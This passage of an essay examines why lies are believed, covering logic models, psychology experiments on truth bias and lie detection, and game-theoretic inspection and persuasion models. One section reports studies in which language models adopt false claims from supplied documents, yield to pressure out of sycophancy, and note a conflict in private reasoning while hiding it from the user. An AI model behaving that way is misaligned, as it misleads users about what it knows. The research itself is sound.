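The more readily a listener allows for mistakes, the less he believes an implausible statement and the less he blames the speaker for it. Carol's reaction is the extreme case.

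Lost trust carries over to the speaker's next statement. Suppose that honest speakers are never wrong, and that she next makes an unrelated claim to which the listener gives a prior of 0.5. His belief in the new claim rises to only 0.52 if her earlier claim was the one with a prior of 0.01, compared with 0.85 if the earlier claim had a prior of 0.5. An implausible lie can therefore make a liar's next lie less likely to be believed, but only by listeners who do not take the first for an honest mistake.

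The formula also implies that a speaker's reputation matters most when the listener is unsure. If his prior for a statement is 0.5, hearing it from a speaker he trusts at 0.9 raises his belief to 0.91, while hearing it from one he trusts at 0.5 raises it to 0.67. With a prior of 0.01, the figures are 0.09 and 0.02, and with a prior of 0.99, he is practically certain whichever speaker he hears. *When does source information help?*, a 2020 preprint on how readers check what they read, reports this pattern in people. Participants rated statements from more and less competent sources as true or false. They were more inclined to accept a statement from a competent source, and the difference was much larger when the statement was uncertain than when it was plainly true or false. The experimenters varied competence, not honesty, but a listener has similar reason to discount ignorant and dishonest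 speakers.

Repetition should make no difference to a listener who reasons this way. Both honest and dishonest speakers will repeat *p* once they have said it, so hearing it again from the same person leaves the belief at 0.91 or 0.09.

### Do people use what they know?

Van Ditmarsch's listener compares each statement with everything she believes, and does so without effort. Psychologists disagree about how far people resemble her.

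Social psychologists have usually regarded checking a statement against one's knowledge as deliberate and demanding. Many researchers on language comprehension regard it as part of understanding a sentence, since a reader who builds a mental picture of what a text describes will notice what does not fit. *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2009) compared these views and supported the second. In its first two experiments, participants rejected false assertions efficiently when they held beliefs relevant to whether the assertions were true.

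If that is right, the effort of detecting lies cannot be the whole reason why people believe them, because a listener who already believes the opposite can reject a lie with little effort. Effort would matter mainly when she has no relevant knowledge and would have to find out whether the statement is true.

But people do not always use the knowledge they have. They tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake this ease, or fluency, for a sign of truth. Psychologists had assumed that knowledge protects people from the effect, so that repetition could not persuade someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean that the Atlantic is larger.

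*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) tested the assumption that people who know the truth won't be swayed by a repeated falsehood. The first experiment assessed participants' knowledge using norms for how widely each fact is known and a test that each participant took afterwards. Repetition made statements seem truer even to participants who knew better. The second experiment compared two statistical models of how people judge truth. In one, people search their memory for the answer and rely on fluency, the ease with which they process a statement, only if they find nothing. In the other, fluency can determine the judgment before people use their knowledge. The model that puts fluency first fit the data better. Fazio and colleagues call this failure to use stored knowledge "knowledge neglect".

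These results conflict less than the titles of the two papers suggest. A rating can rise without the participant coming to believe the statement, for instance from "certainly false" to "probably false". Participants may also judge a sentence by how familiar it feels when they answer, without changing what they believe about oceans. Richter and colleagues studied assertions on which their readers had beliefs to apply. Both findings are compatible with the view that a prior belief blocks a lie if the listener recalls the belief when hearing the lie. The logic cannot represent this condition, because its agents always use the beliefs they hold.

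People are also slower than expected to reject a falsehood, such as that most forms of mental illness are contagious, after reading a story whose characters take it for granted. A liar facing a knowledgeable audience can therefore repeat the lie or include it in a story about something else. Neither the skeptical rule nor Bayes' rule accounts for these tactics.

### False statements and the stored knowledge of language models

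Language models, the programs behind chatbots, allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can ask the same question with and without the false statement. The experimenter keeps the questions that the model answers correctly from what it learned in training (its stored or "parametric" knowledge), adds a false statement and counts how often the answer changes. A changed answer does not necessarily mean a changed belief, because users often want a model to work with the text they supply, and the model may only be following an apparent request to do so.

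How well a model's stored knowledge withstands a falsehood depends greatly on how the falsehood is presented. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven supposed fellow participants. The models switched from their own judgment to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when told to reason step by step before answering. They conformed less on tasks they were better at solving, as expected if firmer prior beliefs are harder to shift.

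Documents were far more persuasive. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) began with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept 86 that had a plausible wrong option and that each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a document for each question, arguing for the wrong option. The five models chose the wrong option in most cases when they were given the document with the question.

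Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. The documents gave reasons for their answers, which the participants did not. Luo and colleagues also chose plausible wrong options and tested different models. Still, the models adopted the documents' claims more often than careful weighing of evidence seems to justify. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer should give it up only for a document that is more than 19 times as likely to exist if its claim is true as if it is false. Either the models treat the documents as evidence that strong, or they are not weighing them against their prior beliefs.

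As the graded account predicts, the models were least likely to adopt claims from an older set of test documents whose falsehoods are blatant. When Luo and colleagues embedded their own documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models pointed out the conflict in nearly all cases where the document was very implausible, but in only about a quarter where it was very plausible. Prior knowledge thus helped the models catch the errors that a human reader would probably have caught anyway.

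The wording of a false statement also affects whether a model goes along with it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) contradicted each of 3,462 facts in 19 ways, from a flat assertion that London is the capital of France to hearsay, sarcasm and baby talk. It counted a model as following the user only if the model then affirmed the falsehood and also denied the truth. Models followed commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority and sentences addressed to a child more than average. They were less inclined to follow reports of what somebody's brother believes and hesitant statements, and it is reasonable to give less weight to "might be". "Suppose London is the capital of France" also scored high, but this isn't evidence of gullibility, because a model that plays along with a supposition has not been deceived.

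Larger models in the Llama and Gemma families followed false statements less than smaller ones did, but in the Qwen family size made little difference among the versions trained to follow instructions. Du and colleagues suspect that larger models store more knowledge and so have stronger priors. All the models they tested had at most 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Trust in the source has a separate effect, and not always for good reasons. Soffer and colleagues told some models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and that the seven others belonged to "Group Green". The labels carried no information about who was likely to be right, so they gave a Bayesian listener no reason to trust greens less than blues. Yet conformity fell from 13.3% to 4.2%, and it rose to 16.4% when the wrong answers came from the model's own group.

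### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

Models can notice a false claim and still accept it, much as a person can detect a lie and still believe it. In the multiple-choice experiment, Luo and colleagues found that about a third of responses mentioned a conflict between the document and what the model knew. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, but some, particularly Gemini and Qwen, mentioned it and still chose the wrong one. Gemini and the two open-weight models also noted the conflict more often in their private reasoning than in the answer shown to the user, so a user may have no way of knowing that the model had noticed the error.

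Models that work through a task in many steps have more opportunities to lose track of a conflict. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave such agents two contradictory passages, one of which agreed with the model's stored answer. A skeptical agent would keep that answer and ignore the other passage. An agent running on GPT-5 got 3.2% of these questions right, compared with 58.4% when both passages agreed with the truth, and the three other configurations with results also lost more than 30 points. The drop does not show that the agents abandoned correct beliefs, because Sun and colleagues selected questions on which the model's answer was stable, not necessarily correct. In the recorded steps, the agents mentioned the competing answers most in the first tenth of a run. Several then did little about the conflict and gave wrong final answers without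 expressing doubt. Prompting the agents to be more candid often made them admit uncertainty more, with some loss of accuracy.

Reasoning about the right evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will reject a false claim either. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models received a message from another agent along with evidence for the task. Some of them cited the correct evidence step by step and then adopted the other agent's wrong conclusion. This failure resembles knowledge neglect in people, except that the models went against evidence they had just read rather than stored knowledge.

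### Corrections that fail

The skeptical rule treats truths and falsehoods alike, so a wrong belief should be about as hard to correct as a right belief is to overturn with a lie. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compares models that began with the right answer and then saw other agents agree on a wrong one with models that began with a wrong answer and saw others agree on the right one. The wrong majority had a larger effect than the right one, contrary to what the rule predicts. Models were also more likely to choose an answer when an agent labelled as an authority endorsed it, whether that answer was right or wrong.

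The asymmetry may arise because the questions a model gets wrong are harder, which makes it less able to recognise a correct answer. That would not explain a similar imbalance among agents who rely on each other's reports. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents pooled evidence to recover a fact while one member gave false testimony. Among agents who held only true evidence after the first round of discussion, 82.87% also held the false testimony by the second. Only 38.31% of those who held only the false testimony after the first round also held the true evidence by the second. An agent that holds both does not necessarily believe the lie, but the groups that reached a wrong consensus also had the true evidence available.

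## Belief by default and the base rate of lies

People often hear statements about which they have no prior belief, so if a statement is a lie, they have no contrary belief that would lead them to reject it. Van Ditmarsch's agents all accept such statements by definition. Psychologists disagree about whether people do the same, and about why.

### Truth-default theory

In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) proposed that people normally presume others to be honest until something makes them suspicious. Under this presumption, the truth-default, a person does not judge whether a statement is honest, because it does not occur to her that the speaker might be lying. This differs from truth bias, which is the tendency to judge more statements honest than actually are.

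Experimenters can measure truth bias by asking participants who is lying, but the question makes participants think about lying. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, notes that participants in typical experiments seldom judge a speaker's honesty unless asked. He suggests that outside the laboratory, a personal stake in the outcome may prompt people to judge honesty without being asked.

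Levine's listener can become suspicious because she sees a motive for lying, notices that the speaker looks shifty, hears a warning from someone else, or finds that the story is incoherent or conflicts with what she knows. Van Ditmarsch's logic includes only the last of these reasons.

On his website, Levine argues that presuming honesty makes sense because most communication is honest most of the time, although it leaves people vulnerable to occasional deceit. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, an essay for general readers, he also defends the presumption as efficient, calling the assessment of every incoming bit of information "an unthinkable burden". David Markowitz, another communication researcher, says in Higley (2025), *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, that constant doubt would take effort and strain relationships.

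The rarity of lies and the effort needed to detect them could each explain, without the other, why lies are usually believed, and van Ditmarsch appeals only to the effort.

### Automatic acceptance or vigilance

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the stronger claim, which he traced to Spinoza, that people cannot understand a statement without at first accepting it. Rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. On the rival view, which he attributed to Descartes, people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people just after they have understood a false statement should leave them believing it.

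*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) tested whether people believe statements by default. Participants read sentences that supposedly explained words of the Hopi language, such as "A monishna is a star". After each sentence, they learned whether it was true or false. On some trials they also had to respond to a tone, which interrupted their thinking. The interruption made them more likely to remember false sentences as true, but no more likely to remember true sentences as false.

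If Gilbert is right, listeners believe by default because understanding a statement involves believing it, not because they have weighed the effort of checking. Effort matters only for undoing the belief afterward.

But participants could not judge for themselves what a monishna is. When Richter and colleagues used assertions about which readers had relevant beliefs, the readers rejected the false ones efficiently. Automatic acceptance may therefore be limited to statements about which the listener has no relevant beliefs. Misremembering a label is also weaker evidence of belief than acting on a falsehood. In Gilbert's favour, Pantazi and colleagues (2018) found that information marked as false affected people's judgments and memories even when nothing distracted them.

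Sperber, Mercier and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue on evolutionary grounds that people are not gullible by nature. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them, and communication would break down. Since it has not, they conclude that listeners must have ways of filtering what they hear. They describe two kinds of filter, one for whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and one for whether the content fits what the listener already believes. They think listeners trust speakers while staying alert, much as a pedestrian in a crowd trusts others not to walk into him but still keeps half an eye on them.

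This is closer to Levine's theory than it looks, because his theory also requires some monitoring before suspicion begins. His listener becomes suspicious when a story conflicts with what she knows, and she can notice the conflict only if she was already comparing the two. The remaining dispute is over how much people monitor and how often monitoring leads them to doubt a speaker.

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, give experimental evidence that people can be vigilant. In their game, a sender sees the true state and reports it, truthfully or not, to a receiver, who accepts the report or calls it a lie. Bigger lies earn the sender more if the receiver accepts them, but are less plausible. Receivers took into account both how likely the reported state was and what the sender stood to gain. However, they had strong reason to be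 vigilant, because the game was about lying and they lost by being fooled, so the experiment doesn't show that people usually reason this way.

A third account, the adaptive lie detector account, explains belief without a default. Levine and Street compare it with truth-default theory in *Lie–truth judgments*. On this account, people reason roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. They use any evidence they have about the speaker, and if that evidence is weak, they rely on what they know about the setting. Most people are honest in most settings, so people judging a statement usually guess "honest". The two theories therefore predict much the same behaviour from different mental processes.

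Belief by default and belief based on the base rate of lies should lead to different judgments when listeners expect lies. Street and Richardson (2014), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told participants that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers they were about to watch would be truthful, and had them indicate moment by moment whether they thought each speaker was lying. The announced share influenced judgments early in a statement, but not lastingly. People evidently use base rates, though less steadily than a Bayesian would.

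People can also lean towards disbelief outside the laboratory. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that participants tended slightly to judge online news false rather than true. Van Ditmarsch's claim that "it is typical to be believed" is therefore better read as applying to ordinary conversation than to all communication.

### How well people judge lies

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages. The judges did not know the speakers, decided in real time and had no lie detector or special training. A typical message lasted 52 seconds. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the messages were lies.

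On average, judges correctly classified 61.34% of truthful messages and 47.55% of lies. Their overall accuracy was about 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They judged about 57% of the messages to be honest, a tendency called the truth bias.

Accuracy varied little, and fewer than one in seven groups averaged more than 60%. Suspicion varied more. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also wrongly accused more honest speakers, so suspicion mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

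A truth bias of 57% only weakly supports the view that people normally believe what they hear. Levine can reply that asking people about lies interrupts their default belief, so these experiments should understate it. That is plausible, but it also means that the best-known figures on truth bias measure default belief only indirectly.

The bias also depends on what judges can see and hear. Judges called 59% of speakers honest when they could only hear them, and 52% when they could only see them. When judges saw speakers who had a special motive to be believed, the bias reversed, and they called only 47% honest.

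Bond and DePaulo explain these patterns by a double standard. People treat their own lies as minor and practical, but think of other liars as wicked and tormented by guilt. Calling a stranger a liar is therefore a serious accusation, and they hesitate to make it unless he looks tormented. This stereotype fits a nervous honest speaker better than a relaxed liar. If this explanation is right, part of the truth bias comes from the social consequences of accusing someone, which are separate from the effort of finding out whether he lied.

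People who judge whether someone is lying might do badly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations in four meta-analyses. It attributes the errors more to the lack of signs, and concludes that making liars and honest speakers behave more differently would help judges more than teaching them what to look for.

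### The effect of the base rate

Experimenters use equal numbers of lies and truths for convenience, which makes judging whether a statement is true look more useful than it usually is. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind.

Suppose that a listener hears 1,000 statements, of which 900 are honest and 100 are lies, and judges each with the average accuracy in the meta-analysis:

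| | She judges it honest | She judges it a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 900 honest statements | 552 | 348 |
| 100 lies | 52 | 48 |

She is right about 600 of the 1,000 statements, or 60%. If she had believed everything, she would have been right about 900. Of the 396 statements she judges to be lies, only 48 are, or 12%. Since 10% of all statements are lies, a statement she judges to be a lie is only slightly more likely to be one than a statement picked at random.

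By Bayes' rule, her verdict of "lie" multiplies the odds of a lie by only 1.23, because she gives it to 47.55% of lies and 38.66% of honest statements. If the odds start at 1 to 9, her verdict raises the probability of a lie from 10% to about 12%.

The comparison changes as lies become more common:

| Share of lies | Judging each statement | Believing everything | Disbelieving everything | Chance that a statement judged a lie is one |
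|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% right | 90% right | 10% right | 12% |
| 30% | 57% right | 70% right | 30% right | 35% |
| 50% | 54% right | 50% right | 50% right | 55% |
| 80% | 50% right | 20% right | 80% right | 83% |

Judging each statement individually gives the most correct answers only if between about 45% and 54% of statements are lies. Below that range, people would be right more often by believing every statement, and above it by believing none. The usual laboratory base rate of 50% falls within this range.

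The listener in these figures is equally suspicious at every base rate. A sensible listener would accuse fewer people as lies became rarer, and would do better than the table shows. But because her judgments are so inaccurate, she would have to ignore almost all her suspicions to match the listener who believes everything.

The calculation assumes that judging a speaker takes no time or effort, yet it still implies that a listener who can only watch and listen should believe most speakers. This weakens van Ditmarsch's explanation of belief by default. Time and effort become important when the listener could use a more accurate test, such as telephoning the bank.

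### When believing a lie does more harm

Counting correct answers gives every mistake the same weight, but paying a forged invoice may cost an office far more than delaying a genuine one.

If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, a listener who judges each statement avoids believing 48 lies but disbelieves 348 honest statements, or about 7.3 per lie avoided. Judging is therefore better than believing everything only if believing a lie does more than 7.3 times as much harm as disbelieving the truth. Disbelieving everything would also protect her from the other 52 lies, but she would disbelieve another 552 honest statements, or about 10.5 per lie. If believing a lie is more than 10.5 times as harmful, she should disbelieve everything instead of relying on her judgment. In practice the clerk would check the invoice, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the check costs.

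The base rate also differs between speakers. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said none, and 5% told almost half of all the lies reported. If 5% of people tell half the lies, they each tell on average 19 times as many as everyone else. These figures are self-reported, and the most frequent liars may have answered less honestly than others. Still, a listener who believes most people and distrusts a few with a record of lying would do better than one who applies the same base rate to everyone.

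### Believing most statements and believing most lies

Listeners can believe most statements and still reject most lies. If 900 of 1,000 statements are honest, a listener who believes those 900 and rejects the 100 lies believes 90% of what she hears. Van Ditmarsch's first claim, that a lie usually succeeds because belief is normal, therefore needs the further premise that listeners respond to lies much as they respond to honest statements.

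The experiments support this premise for strangers in a laboratory. Judges called 61% of truthful messages and 52% of lies honest. But 52% is only a slight majority, and the judges were rating whether the speaker was honest, which is different from believing what the speaker said.

Everyday lies could succeed more or less often than laboratory lies. Everyday liars can choose what to say, and in Oey and colleagues' second experiment, liars suited their lies to what the audience believed, even when they knew the audience was wrong. Bond and DePaulo point out that most lies are small, so the liar has little reason to look troubled. Suiting a lie to the audience and looking untroubled would both help it succeed. But people tend to lie when they have something to gain, and a visible motive makes listeners more suspicious. The success rate of everyday lies can't be inferred from the laboratory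 figures, because laboratory lies are not a sample of everyday ones.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

A judge who watches a stranger for 52 seconds cannot ask a question, look anything up or consult someone who knows the speaker. Oey and colleagues criticize research on lie detection for concentrating on superficial signs, such as facial expressions and pauses, and neglecting how a speaker's statements relate to what the listener knows. Low accuracy on such tasks may be a poor measure of how well people detect lies when they have more information.

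Context helps people judge whether a speaker is lying. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave some participants background information they could compare with what the speaker said. These participants averaged 75% correct, compared with 57% for those without it.

Questioning can help too, especially if the questioner has evidence the suspect doesn't know about. Hartwig and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, had police trainees interview people who were either guilty or innocent of a staged theft. Half of the trainees had learned to ask open questions about the evidence before revealing it. An innocent person will usually mention having been near the stolen object, whereas a guilty one may deny it, which contradicts the evidence. Both groups of trainees had the same case file, but the trained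 interviewers were right 85% of the time and the untrained ones 56%.

Some questioning techniques need no outside evidence. *Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026) studies a method in which the interviewer asks people for their opinion and then asks them to argue the opposite side. Truth tellers give their real view in the first answer, while people lying about their opinion give theirs in the second and pretend it is not their own. The interviewer can compare the two answers.

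Even a much better judge may have reason to believe by default. Suppose an interviewer correctly identifies 85% of lies and 85% of honest statements. If only 10% of statements are lies, she would be right more often by believing everything (90% of the time instead of 85%), and only 39% of the people she accuses are lying. Leaving aside the resources the interview takes, her judgments do less harm than believing everything if believing a lie is more than 1.6 times as harmful as disbelieving the truth. For the average laboratory judge, it would have to be more than 7.3 times as harmful.

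Some researchers think that averages also hide real experts. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman found that a minority of psychotherapists can quickly tell when people lie about their feelings, and that insightful police officers can do the same with lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree. They argue that short tests exaggerate the differences between judges, because a few lucky guesses can make someone look gifted. They devised a statistical correction for this.

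The findings also figure in a philosophical dispute about when we are entitled to believe what others tell us. Elizabeth Fricker holds that a hearer should monitor speakers for signs that they are insincere or ill-informed. *Deception detection research* objects that her theory relies on the popular idea that liars give themselves away, which decades of experiments contradict. The objection is strongest against monitoring a speaker's manner. Checking whether a story fits the available evidence did raise accuracy in the experiments on context and questioning.

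### Language models as judges of lies

People can trust machines too. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) begins with students who used references that a chatbot had made up. Other researchers have asked whether language models believe people by default.

In the first such comparison, *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and early models. People judged 59–64% of the messages honest, while the models judged 67–99% honest. When nobody asked about deception, GPT-4 did not bring it up, which is what Levine's theory predicts for people.

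*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested eight newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three differently worded questions. In the main comparison, models trained to reason step by step called 59% of the reviews honest, and the others called 71% honest. Reasoning did not always reduce the bias toward belief. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, called 79% of the reviews honest, while its ordinary model, V3, called 55% honest.

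The wording of the question made a large difference to some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 67% of the reviews honest when the question was neutral, but averaged 45% over all three questions. It must therefore have called only about a third of them honest when the question stressed that reviews might be deceptive. A model's truth bias can thus vary too much to summarise in a single figure. OpenAI's o3 did best when the question raised the possibility of deception, recognising 75% of the fake reviews and 74% of the genuine ones. That is far above the human average of 54%, although judging written reviews is a different task from judging filmed strangers.

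*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that a model's truth bias varied more between sets of texts than between languages. When the model mistook a lie for the truth, it often gave the text's honest tone or coherence as the reason. It also tended to treat statements that seemed factually correct as honest, so it would miss a lie that happened to be true.

In some settings, models suspect too many people of lying. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. It was truth-biased when people described their feelings towards friends, calling 72% of them honest. But it judged more than three-quarters of the people questioned about cheating to be liars. In one experiment that Higley describes, it recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

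With equal numbers of lies and truths, a judge that calls most statements lies would be right 53% of the time, about as often as people are. With 10% lies, it would be right only 26% of the time, compared with 60% for people, because it would accuse most of the honest speakers. Markowitz and Levine's preprint reports an even lower accuracy, 15.9%, for interviews with a realistic base rate of lies. Judges that are equally accurate in a balanced test can therefore differ widely in accuracy when lies are rare.

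All these models are old by current standards, and their scores may not carry over to newer ones. The scores also raise a problem that does not arise in the same way with people. A model may call a statement honest because it presumes honesty, or because it has learned that users like agreement (sycophancy). *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two by measuring how far models abandon their answers under pressure. Giving in lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average, and reasoning models drifted as much as the others. A designer who wants a model to doubt what it is told may therefore have to correct both tendencies, since a model that no longer presumes honesty could still agree with whoever insists.

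## When checking a statement is worth its cost

An office clerk who receives an invoice for repairs does not have to guess whether the supplier is honest. She can telephone the building and ask whether anyone did the work. The call takes time, so it is worth making only if

```
chance of a lie × chance that the check exposes it × loss from believing it  >  checking cost
```

Suppose a call costs the office 1, paying a false invoice costs it 20, and a call always exposes a lie. The clerk should call if she puts the chance of a lie above 5%. If calls expose only half of all lies, the threshold rises to 10%. Below the threshold she does better to pay without calling, although she will sometimes pay for work that nobody did. The threshold applies to each invoice separately, so she may pay her regular suppliers without a call and still check an unfamiliar one.

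This rule makes van Ditmarsch's remark about the cost of detection precise, but also limits when it applies. The clerk can also avoid the cost of a call by refusing to pay. If refusing a genuine invoice costs the office 5, refusing is cheaper than checking once the chance of a lie exceeds 80%. The cost of checking is therefore a reason to believe by default only where lies are rare, and becomes a reason to disbelieve by default where most statements are lies.

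### When the liar responds

The share of lies is not fixed, because suppliers can work out how often the office checks. Suppose that every supplier would lie if it paid. A supplier gains 5 from a false invoice that the office pays and loses 15 if the office exposes it. The payoffs, with the supplier's first, are:

| | Office checks | Office pays without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier lies | −15, −1 | 5, −20 |
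| Supplier is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the office never checked, suppliers would always lie. It would then pay to check everything, which would make suppliers honest, and the checks would become a waste of money. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which suppliers sometimes lie and the office sometimes checks, each at a rate that leaves the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour:

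```
office indifferent:      20 × share of lies = 1                        share of lies   = 1/20 = 5%
supplier indifferent:    5 × (1 − share checked) = 15 × share checked  share checked   = 5/20 = 25%
```

The office checks 25% of invoices, so 75% of lies succeed even though nobody involved is naive. It exposes 1.25% of all invoices as false and believes the rest, about 4% of which are lies.

Each side's rate depends mainly on the other side's payoffs, as changing one number at a time makes clear:

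| Change | Share of lies | Share checked | Lies that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| Penalty 45 instead of 15 | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| Supplier's gain 10 instead of 5 | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Checking cost 0.2 instead of 1 | 1% | 25% | 75% |
| Office's loss 40 instead of 20 | 2.5% | 25% | 75% |
| A check exposes only half of lies | 10% | 50% | 75% |

A larger penalty makes the office check less and leaves the share of lies unchanged. If that share fell below 5%, the office would stop checking, and lying would become worthwhile again. Lowering the cost of checking does reduce lying, because the office then has reason to check even when lies are rarer. This is one reason to look for technical ways to lower that cost.

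The last column is hard to reconcile with van Ditmarsch's explanation. In this game, raising the cost of checking makes lies more common but not more likely to succeed, because how often a lie succeeds depends only on what the liar stands to gain and lose.

His explanation works better if most suppliers would never lie. Suppose only 3% are willing to lie. Paying every invoice unchecked costs the office at most 0.6 per invoice, which is less than the price of a call. So the office never checks, the 3% always lie, and every lie succeeds because checking is too expensive. Real populations may be closer to this case, since most people in the survey by Serota, Levine and Boster reported telling no lies in the previous day.

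The office would also do better if it could commit to a rate of checking. In the mixed equilibrium, it loses 1 per invoice on average, whether it checks or not. If it committed to checking slightly more than 25% of invoices, nobody would lie, and the calls would cost only about 0.25 per invoice. But once suppliers are honest, calls catch no lies, so a clerk who is free to choose will stop calling.

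Committing the office to a fixed rate of checking also makes penalties deter lying again. If it always checks 20% of invoices, a lie gains the supplier 1 on average when the penalty is 15 but loses him 5 when the penalty is 45. The claim that penalties do not deter therefore holds only if the checker responds to changes in the amount of lying.

Economists call this an inspection game and usually apply it to crime. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version for real money. In each of 30 rounds, some participants could steal 5 points from one another, while others could pay 5 points to inspect them and earned 10 for catching a thief. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. A thief kept the stolen points even when caught, so the predicted rate of inspection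 was 5/6, or 83%, under the mild punishment and 5/25, or 20%, under the severe one. The predicted rate of theft was 50% under both.

Inspections fell when punishment rose, but by less than predicted, and thefts fell by more than inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are imperfect strategists. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reports the same pattern and adds that people learn slowly in such situations. The participants were stealing, not lying, but the incentives have the same structure, so penalties for lying may still deter human players. The theoretical result is a better guide to agents that calculate well and adjust quickly.

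### When better detection leads to more lies

In the checking game, a listener who gets better at detecting lies hears fewer of them, but *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) describes a setting in which the listener hears more lies.

Their example is a politician who always wants war, addressing voters who want only good wars. He knows whether a given war would be good. Fact-checkers expose each false statement with a fixed probability and never flag a true one. The politician commits in advance to how often he will lie in each situation, and the voters know these rates. Ederer and Min illustrate the model with a prior of one in three that a war is good, and voters who support a war if they think the chance is at least one in two. For 90 possible wars, 30 of them good, their formulas give:

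| Chance that a lie is exposed | Lies told | Lies exposed | Bad wars that voters support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 72 | 54 | 18 |

Without fact-checkers, the politician calls the 30 good wars good and lies about 30 of the 60 bad ones. Half of the wars he calls good are good, which is just enough for the voters to believe him. If fact-checkers expose a quarter of his lies, the claims they don't expose become more credible, so he can lie about 40 bad wars and still be believed. Thirty of those lies go unexposed, as many as before.

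He can offset better detection in this way until the chance of exposure reaches 50%, when he is lying about every bad war. Up to that point, the voters choose correctly in 60 cases out of 90, the same as if they ignored him and rejected every war. Ederer and Min point out that a listener who had to pay for lie detection should buy it only if it raised the chance of exposure above 50%, since a smaller improvement would be worth nothing to her.

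Past the threshold, detection does help the voters, but the politician also starts calling good wars bad. At a detection rate of 75%, he does this for 16 of the good wars. Fact-checkers expose 12 of these lies, and the voters conclude that those wars are good. The voters can't distinguish the other 4 from the 4 bad wars that he honestly calls bad. Each of these eight wars therefore has an even chance of being good, so the voters support them all, and the politician gains from his lies without anyone having to believe them.

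This result rests on different assumptions from the checking game. A politician caught lying loses only support for that war, whereas the supplier pays a penalty of 15. Without the penalty, the supplier would also keep lying unless the office checked every invoice. Ederer and Min acknowledge that a dislike of being caught would work against their result. Fact-checking in their model is also free and happens at a fixed rate, so voters never have to decide whether a check is worthwhile.

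The result also depends on the politician's commitment to his announced strategy. Ederer and Min contrast it with earlier work by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, in which the speaker cannot commit and detection reduces lying. But partial commitment can be enough. If fact-checkers expose a quarter of lies, the politician can still offset their work as long as his announced strategy binds him at least a third of the time. In a revised version of the paper, Min and Ederer (2025) add that better detection can even leave the listener worse off when commitment is partial.

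The politician can also avoid lying if he is allowed to say nothing. He stays silent about all 30 good wars and 30 of the bad ones, and truthfully calls the other 30 bad. When he is silent, the war is equally likely to be good or bad, so the voters support it, and fact-checkers have no lie to expose.

Ederer and Min motivate the model with the example of Donald Trump, who made more than 20,000 false or misleading claims in his first term as president, at a rate that rose as fact-checking intensified. Much else changed in those years, so one politician's record can't show what effect fact-checking had. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, cite studies in which fact-checking reduced lying by politicians. Fact-checking can have either effect, depending on how much being caught lying harms the speaker.

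### Cheap talk and credulous listeners

Often a listener cannot check a statement at all. Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot verify it. Van Ditmarsch uses the term more narrowly, for promises that the speaker does not intend to keep. In the standard economic model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, how much a listener can believe depends on how far her interests differ from the speaker's.

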